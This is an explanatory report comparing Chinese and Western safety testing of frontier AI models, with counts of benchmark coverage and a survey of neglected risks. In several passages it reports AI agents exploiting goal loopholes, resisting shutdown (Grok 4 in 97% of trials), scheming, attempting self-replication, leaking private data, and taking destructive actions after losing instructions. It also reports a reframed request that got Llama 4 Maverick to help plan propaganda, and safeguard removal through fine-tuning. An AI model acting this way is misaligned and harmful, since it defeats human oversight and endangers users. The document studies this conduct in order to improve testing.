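OpenAI and Anthropic test for "uncontrolled AI research" mainly by measuring how much AI research a model can do. In Shanghai, Liu and colleagues instead studied whether agents develop unsafe habits as they store memories and build their own tools. Agents continued to exploit loopholes in their goals and reuse unsafe tools, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. The researchers also observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no clear decline in safety.

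In the Shanghai self-replication test, a model has to install a working copy of itself on another machine without supervision. The new edition adds a scenario in which the model is repeatedly threatened with termination. UK AISI's RepliBench tests the component skills separately, so it can show which ones a model still lacks. In late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. The Shanghai test comes closer to showing whether a model can combine these skills and how it behaves when threatened.

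### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia regularly tests models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, so its results can show trends that occasional outside tests would miss.

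In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The misuse finding agrees with UK AISI's finding that its experts needed much longer than before to get past models' safeguards.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is alarming if the tests stayed the same, but the new version may have changed what the indices measure. Models' rapid progress at hacking in 2026 makes some real increase likely. UK AISI publishes success rates on particular tasks, which are easier to interpret than an index but harder to combine into an overall assessment of risk.

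### What the government requires

China's main official list of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written under TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, introduced principles for grading risks by severity (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body, found that the new version kept the Communist Party's focus on "information content risks" and added AI's effects on jobs and its misuse for CBRN weapons. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, said the main objective had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

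Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and AI's use in biology.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules for generative AI but then held back from new binding laws, and has kept its influence through yearly updates to the framework by TC260, a standards committee. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at a Beijing university, has said that China's frontier AI regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming. She said it relies mainly on researchers acting ethically and companies reporting to the government in time.

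Chinese testing treats political content much more strictly than Western testing does. Research in the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, found political requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI. The standards treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk, which can lead to content being removed before publication.

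China also requires security assessments of some companion chatbots. Since 15 July 2026, platforms that host humanlike chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users have had to submit one, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. This requirement is based on the number of users, whereas developers' safety frameworks are usually based on what a model can do. It could therefore apply to a popular chatbot whose capabilities fall below a developer's threshold, but would not apply to a dangerous model with few users.

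Chinese and European requirements are nearly opposite. The four risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess include weapons and loss of control. China requires control over content, but its official advice on catastrophic risks mostly leaves testing to developers and researchers.

### The same domains, tested differently

| Domain | Published Chinese testing | Main difference from Western testing |
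|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI, CAICT | Western testers have published harder simulated attacks and tests on newer models |
| Biology and chemistry | Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025, Concordia AI | Western testers also run studies with volunteers and use models without safeguards |
| Nuclear and radiological | Not a separate domain for Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI | The EU Code requires an assessment |
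| Loss of control | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | Western evaluators have had access to developers' internal records |
| Manipulation | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Recent Shanghai tests use AI models as the targets; UK AISI has studied people at large scale |
| Political and social content | CAICT | CAISI treats censorship as the problem |

In biology, the Shanghai laboratory's tests are much like those of Western developers. Models diagnose errors in laboratory protocols, as they do in OpenAI's tests, and answer questions about dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The laboratory also records whether the models refuse. Its published list of tests doesn't include a laboratory study of human uplift.

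Chinese and Western testing for loss of control differ partly because evaluators have different access. An outside laboratory can test whether a publicly available model deceives people or copies itself, but it can't find out what the model did inside the company that built it. METR and Redwood could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them its records. Chinese developers may privately allow something similar, but then the public doesn't benefit from the findings in the same way.

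Chinese and Western testers disagree most about political content, where both governments sometimes study the same behaviour but want opposite results. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content risk. Western testers also read models' written reasoning, but mainly to look for deception. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A model that refuses a political question in Chinese could pass a Chinese content test and count against its developer in an American one.

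### Missing tests and missing results

Observers abroad can easily underestimate Chinese testing. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing about AI, once concluded that CAICT's tests had shrunk in scope and mostly concerned hallucinations, or made-up facts. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he explains that he had missed detailed tests of coding models that CAICT had published. Outsiders who rely on English sources have probably missed more than he did.

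In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The grades cover the safety and security of coding models, so a high-risk rating doesn't mean that a model could help build a biological weapon.

CAICT doesn't name most of the models it tests. It reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate that rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. Without the model's name, customers can't tell which model to avoid, and foreign testers can't check the result. CAICT's 2026 programme might help, since it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. But companies with weak models have little reason to register, so the published grades may make the industry look better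 than it is.

Chinese testing for nuclear and radiological risks is harder to judge. TC260's framework mentions these risks, but neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia lists them as a separate domain. This may be a gap, or the Chinese state may test for them in secret, as governments elsewhere do. By contrast, the laboratory has tested for biological risks but didn't repeat those tests for the February report, and Concordia continued to monitor the domain.

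### Testing models that anyone can change

Many of the leading Chinese models are open, which affects how they can usefully be tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion by Concordia and Zhipu, advises developers to test what others could turn a model into after release. It recommends fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes and trying to remove its safeguards, since a few harmful training examples can be enough to remove them. Even users without technical skill pose a risk, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model for everyone to download.

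Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also recommend measuring "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Models more capable than the best closed ones would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while models well below that level would need only light checks.

This makes sense when testers are scarce, but it could excuse too much risk. An open model may soon lack the filters and monitoring that an equally capable closed model from eight months ago still has. Tse and colleagues partly address this by telling developers to track how small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

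They apply the method only to misuse and accidents, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than closed release does. Someone who worries about self-replication might disagree, because a developer couldn't shut down an open model that copied itself or behaved badly on thousands of private machines.

Zhipu followed some of this advice with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before the company widened access, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) had criticised Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for talking about existential risk without a quantitative safety plan. The new framework still leaves developers much freedom, because it recommends setting thresholds by "holistic judgment"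 of the model, its users, its setting and society's defences, whereas OpenAI gives specific scores for its biology tests.

### Western tests of Chinese models

CAISI and UK AISI have both estimated how far Chinese models lag behind. DeepSeek published its own estimate for V4, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*:

| Tester | Comparison | Estimated lag |
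|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier, on a range of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 with the best models available | About 3 to 6 months |

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its estimate of how far the model trails the frontier doesn't overlap with DeepSeek's, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. A model can be close to the frontier in mathematics and far behind in hacking. Lutnick told CAISI to compare American AI with that of the country's adversaries, so CAISI has an interest in finding a large gap, while DeepSeek wants customers to think the gap is small. UK AISI has less at stake, and its range falls between the other two estimates, but it measured only hacking.

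DeepSeek doesn't seem to have responded publicly to CAISI's evaluation. Its own figure comes from the technical paper on V4 and isn't a rebuttal.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking shows how its tests mix safety with competition. CAISI found the model weaker at hacking and software engineering than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which is useful for judging risk. It also found that, a month after release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and under 5% as many as OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss. Download counts have some bearing on safety because a flaw could spread further in a popular model, but the US government can also use them to see which developers are winning customers.

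Two Chinese evaluators, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, also test American models. The laboratory found Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 better at hacking than any of the Chinese models in its comparison. This agrees with CAISI's view that American models lead, and the laboratory has no obvious reason to favor American companies.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

After their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

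Neither government has said who would do this. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's staff could work through existing safety institutions. He added that both countries would first need to make companies report serious incidents at home. The same staff could discuss test methods, though China would have to choose among several organisations.

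Chinese and Western testers would probably find it easiest to start working together on public hacking tasks such as Cybench, which both already use. Methods for drawing weapons knowledge out of models would be much harder to share, because they could help the other side's military as well as its safety researchers.

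## Which risks are tested thinly or by nobody?

Two studies have counted what testers publish. One sorted questions from public benchmarks (standard test sets that anyone can run) by the risks they relate to. The other recorded what developers and outsiders report about AI's effects on society. Each study left out many of the tests the other covered, so either one alone makes the gaps in testing look larger than they are.

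### What public benchmarks test

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared public benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice. It covered five benchmarks chosen from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google mention in their public documents, plus Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions. The six contain 194,955 questions. More than half come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and another 30% come from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes.

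The Code lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias. An AI model labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's work, and the two agreed well. The researchers then decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four main risks, and added up the questions:

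| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2% is misleading. Nearly all of it comes from 104,640 questions about hallucination and 56,249 about bias, which the researchers treated as components of manipulation. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, because a wrong factual answer counts as a hallucination. A wrong answer about chemistry doesn't show whether a model could manipulate someone. The 642 questions on manipulation, persuasion and deception make up only 0.3% of the total, so these benchmarks test manipulation about as thinly as loss of control. The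 researchers also seem to have added up labels rather than questions, which would count any question with two relevant labels twice.

The loss-of-control figure also overstates how much that risk is tested. Of the 844 questions counted, 813 concern misalignment, and Prandi and colleagues found that most of these test knowledge of ethical theories rather than how a model behaves.

But the low figures don't show that nobody tests for these risks. MMLU's designers wanted to measure knowledge, so it naturally contains little about hacking. The researchers analysed six benchmarks and left out one from SecureBio, although it was on their own list of benchmarks in use and both OpenAI and Anthropic had used it. They also left out confidential tests by organisations such as METR and Apollo, which they say aren't part of any standard system of public accountability. That is a fair complaint about public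 evidence, and the count does show that a developer couldn't meet the Code's requirements with these six benchmarks alone.

### Newer counts of benchmarks

Public tests for loss of control have since become easier to find. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that test how safely agents behave. Six mainly concern autonomy and control, including UK AISI's RepliBench, on self-replication, and others on covert sabotage and resistance to shutdown. In the shutdown test, Grok 4 resisted in 97% of trials.

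All six tests take place in closed, artificial environments, and small changes to the setup can alter the results. In one test, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, but a developer could still choose the one on which its model looks safest.

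In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found 19 public benchmarks that together cover all four of the Code's main risks, and tested 18 models on 1,188 of their questions. They reworded each question in several ways and also placed it in a realistic work scenario, to see whether a model that passed the original would still behave well. When they counted only a model's worst response to each question, the models' safety scores fell by roughly 15 to 37 points out of 100.

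Public tests now exist for each of the four risks, though Emmerson and colleagues caution that the benchmarks cover some much better than others.

### What developers and outsiders report about society

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. It looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

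Each source received a score for how much detail it gave on each subject. A score of 0 meant it reported nothing, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

The scores probably exaggerate the difference between outside studies and developers' reports. The researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject, so most of the studies they found addressed the subject in question. A developer's report covers a whole model and scored 0 for each subject it left out. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, so a detailed account of a bad test could earn a 3.

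The decline in developers' reporting is harder to explain away. Their average score for reporting environmental impact was about 1.4 to 2.3 in the last three quarters of 2022, but only 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models and only vaguely for the most recent one. The researchers interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad.

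Reuel and colleagues looked at reports from UK AISI, METR and Apollo but excluded them because they are about other subjects, such as biosecurity. This was reasonable for a study of social effects, but it means the 2.64 figure doesn't cover the best-known independent evaluators.

The two counts suggest that public benchmarks and specialist testers leave different gaps. The most widely used public benchmarks contain many questions about facts and stereotypes and very few about weapons, hacking or escape from human control. Specialists such as SecureBio and METR work on those dangers, often with better access, but rarely on bias or privacy. Some risks fall outside both kinds of testing, including the working conditions of data labellers and the long-term effects of chatbots on their users.

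### Who tests what

The table shows who is known to test for each risk. A dash means that the best-known frameworks, system cards and institute publications don't describe a dedicated test, though someone may have run one.

| Risk | Developers | Government bodies | Independent evaluators and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | UK AISI, CAISI, US security agencies, an EU contract | Irregular, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI |
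| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, Anthropic | UK AISI, CAISI, an EU contract | SecureBio, Concordia AI |
| Misalignment and loss of control | OpenAI, Anthropic | UK AISI, an EU contract | METR, Apollo Research |
| Automation of AI research | OpenAI, Anthropic | UK AISI tests related skills | METR |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not a separate domain at OpenAI or Anthropic | US Department of Energy (assigned in 2024), an EU contract | — |
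| Manipulation | Not a separate domain at OpenAI or Anthropic | UK AISI, an EU contract | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Interaction among many agents | OpenAI | — | METR and Redwood's investigation, university researchers |
| Emotional dependence | OpenAI | UK AISI does related research; China requires some assessments | — |
| Bias | Uneven reports | Singapore, India | Many university studies |
| Less-used languages | — | Singapore, the Network's joint tests | African research groups |
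| Labour and environmental costs | Few reports | — | Estimates from incomplete data |
| Concentration of power | — | — | — |

Testing is most concentrated on the risks in the first three rows. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies they studied monitor only two to four risk domains, and that most don't explain why they left others out.

Experts consider some of the neglected risks serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their views after reading one another's reasons. They gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Testers already prioritise two of the five: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.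 The other three were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

These estimates are opinions, and the survey defined catastrophe loosely. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would losses of over $100 billion, a much lower bar. The survey also can't show whether testing an AI model would help. A test can show that a model can explain how to make a weapon, but it would do little to help a government predict unemployment.

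A risk may appear neglected because nobody tests for it or because testers keep their results secret. Researchers may also test for it without any organisation being responsible for continuing the work, or outsiders may lack information that only the developer has. These problems need different remedies, and money for new tests would help with only some of them.

### Manipulation

Manipulation is thinly tested, although UK AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have both worked on it and the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. Outside the EU, no public body seems responsible for checking every frontier model for manipulation.

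Results from existing public tests give some cause for concern. Emmerson and colleagues compared nine developers by their models' worst responses, and seven scored lower on manipulation than on any of the other three risks. In one example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to build an AI system to spread propaganda against feminist movements. When the same request came from a supposed strategist at a consulting firm, with invented meeting notes attached, the model agreed and began to outline the system.

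That example tests whether a model will help a propagandist, but finding out whether the propaganda would change anyone's mind requires experiments with people. Manipulation is also difficult to test automatically because small changes in wording can alter what a question measures. A human reviewer judged that only 16 of 24 modified questions on manipulation still tested the same harm as the originals, compared with 23 of 24 on loss of control.

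### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Testing for nuclear and radiological risks probably happens in secret. The US Department of Energy has the scientists to do it, and Brundage and colleagues list nuclear risk among the subjects of outside tests that use developers' non-public information.

Public evidence is scarce. Prandi and colleagues found only 17 questions on all four kinds of CBRN weapon in their six benchmarks. Most published results also combine the four into one score, so a model could get a reassuring CBRN rating from questions that are nearly all about biology and chemistry.

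Secrecy is easier to justify for nuclear risks than for almost any other risk, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether a model was tested well or not at all. Governments could partly solve this by confirming which models they have tested and how recently, without releasing questions or results.

### Interaction among many agents

Researchers have tested interaction among agents fairly often, but no organisation is clearly responsible for it. Li and colleagues found nine benchmarks devoted to it, more than for any other risk in their catalogue. Among the findings:

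- When agents on a simulated social platform worked together to commit fraud, the share of the population they defrauded roughly doubled.
- Groups of agents leaked private information in messages to one another. Someone who checked only their final answers would have missed 41.7% of the violations.
- In one set of coding tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group under a central coordinator.

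These results suggest that testing agents one at a time can underestimate the risk. But all nine benchmarks use closed environments and give the agents a limited set of tools. None tests how one agent's error spreads through a real product, or what large groups of agents do over long periods. The attack on Hugging Face involved such a group.

OpenAI has since added a test of such behaviour, and METR and Redwood investigated the attack. The EU Code doesn't list interaction between agents as a separate risk, though a company could examine it under loss of control. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 and found that they rarely discussed this risk, and seldom in detail. The documents predate the Hugging Face attack, so officials may pay more attention now.

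A government institute could take responsibility for this testing fairly easily because it requires no classified information. But the institute would need a lot of computing power and a developer's permission to run hundreds of copies of a model at once.

### Concentration of power

Concentration of power is the least tested of these risks. The worry is that AI could help a company, a government or a small group gain extreme control over everyone else. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked it among the five most severe risks, but it is not among the EU Code's four main risks or the ten categories in Li's catalogue.

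Concentration of authority is tested thinly or not at all, partly because it depends largely on who has the models and what they do with them. Testers can't learn from questioning a chatbot whether its owner will dominate an economy. Reuel and colleagues used a classification that separates a model's properties from its effects on society once people use it, and concentration of authority falls in the second group. They left that group out because they were studying models before deployment.

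Testers could still examine parts of the problem, such as whether a model would help to plan a coup, spy on political opponents or rig an election, and whether it secretly favours its developer or a government. Some existing tests come close, including the one in which Llama 4 Maverick accepted a propaganda request. CAISI also has instructions to check whether foreign models spread their governments' influence. Similar checks on American models would be just as useful to US voters.

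It is also unclear who should run such tests. A developer would be assessing whether its own product gives it too much power, and a government institute reports to people who could misuse that power. The case for using independent evaluators is therefore stronger here than for most weapons tests. They should publish their methods, since a secret government assessment would reassure few people.

### Emotional dependence

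OpenAI tests its own models for emotional reliance, and UK AISI does related research. China has gone furthest in assigning responsibility, by requiring assessments of popular companion chatbots.

No public body in Britain, the United States or the EU seems to be specifically responsible for testing this risk. A company that signs the EU Code might examine it as a form of manipulation or a risk to public health, but the Code leaves much of that choice to the company.

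Outside researchers can do some testing for dependence on chatbots without anyone's permission. They could send a chatbot messages from a simulated lonely user and record whether it encourages the user to see friends. But a simulated user can't become dependent, and dependence develops over months. To study it, researchers would have to follow real people for a long time or examine a company's records of how customers use its product. With enough funding, they could run a study of volunteers, but they could see the records only if the developer agreed or a law required it to share them.

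### Labour and environmental costs

Outsiders can't properly assess AI development's effects on workers and the environment because the companies hold the evidence. Reuel and colleagues found that only 15 of 186 release reports from developers (8.06%) mentioned the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Outsiders had published almost nothing on the subject either. To study it, they would need to know how many workers a developer used, in which countries, for what tasks and on what terms, which they can't learn from a model's answers.

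To assess environmental impact, a researcher needs to know how much computing a company used and where, because the same amount of computing can cause very different emissions depending on how local power stations generate electricity. One person interviewed for the study said that some computing providers won't even disclose the postal code of a data centre.

Developers could report more if they wanted to. Meta's release reports averaged 2.75 out of 3 for detail on environmental costs, while Anthropic's averaged 0. Labour is harder to report on because companies and researchers lack reliable ways to measure it, but a company could start by publishing what it pays its contractors' workers.

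These risks concern a company's conduct, so existing labour inspectors and environmental regulators seem better placed to act on them than model testers. Hung and colleagues found little about environmental harm in federal AI documents, but they point out that general laws may cover it anyway. A rule that made developers disclose their energy use and labour practices would achieve more than another benchmark. There is still a gap today, because a regulator in the country where a company trains its model may have no authority in the country where its data labellers live.

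### Less-used languages

Several groups test models in less-used languages, but only intermittently. No institute has promised to repeat the Network's or Singapore's language tests for each new frontier model.

Adan and colleagues searched for evaluations that concerned African languages, users or institutions between November 2022 and December 2025. They found 12 projects that met their criteria among more than 200 candidate sources. Organisations outside Africa led four of the 12. The search may have missed unpublished work, and it included only projects with enough documentation to analyse.

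They also examined who controlled each project's computing power, data, funding and access to models. Groups that designed their own tests but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent. For example, an AI company can provide free credits for a test, then withdraw them before the next model comes out. Cost is another obstacle, because models tend to need more computing power to produce the same amount of useful text in a less-used language, and providers usually charge in US dollars.

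The main shortage is therefore steady money and access, not people who can write the tests. A developer could help by promising several local groups free access to every new model for a few years, without claiming a right to approve what they publish. Otherwise, an update could weaken a model's safeguards in Kiswahili and nobody might notice for months.

### Risks missing from the lists

Testers could test for every risk in the table and still miss one that nobody thought to include. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Only two were suited to discovering unforeseen behaviour, for instance by letting many models interact and observing the results. Only 34% stated which risks they left out. Few developers' frameworks commit them to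 looking for new risk domains.

One example is the risk that an agent loses a safety instruction during a long task. When the agent has more text than it can process at once, its software replaces older material with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may carry on without asking anyone. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing instructions this way, but they found no benchmark that tests for it. Developers may test for it internally. An outside group could also build a test with ordinary customer access, by giving an agent a safety instruction at the start of a very long task and checking whether it still obeys after its software has summarised the conversation several times.
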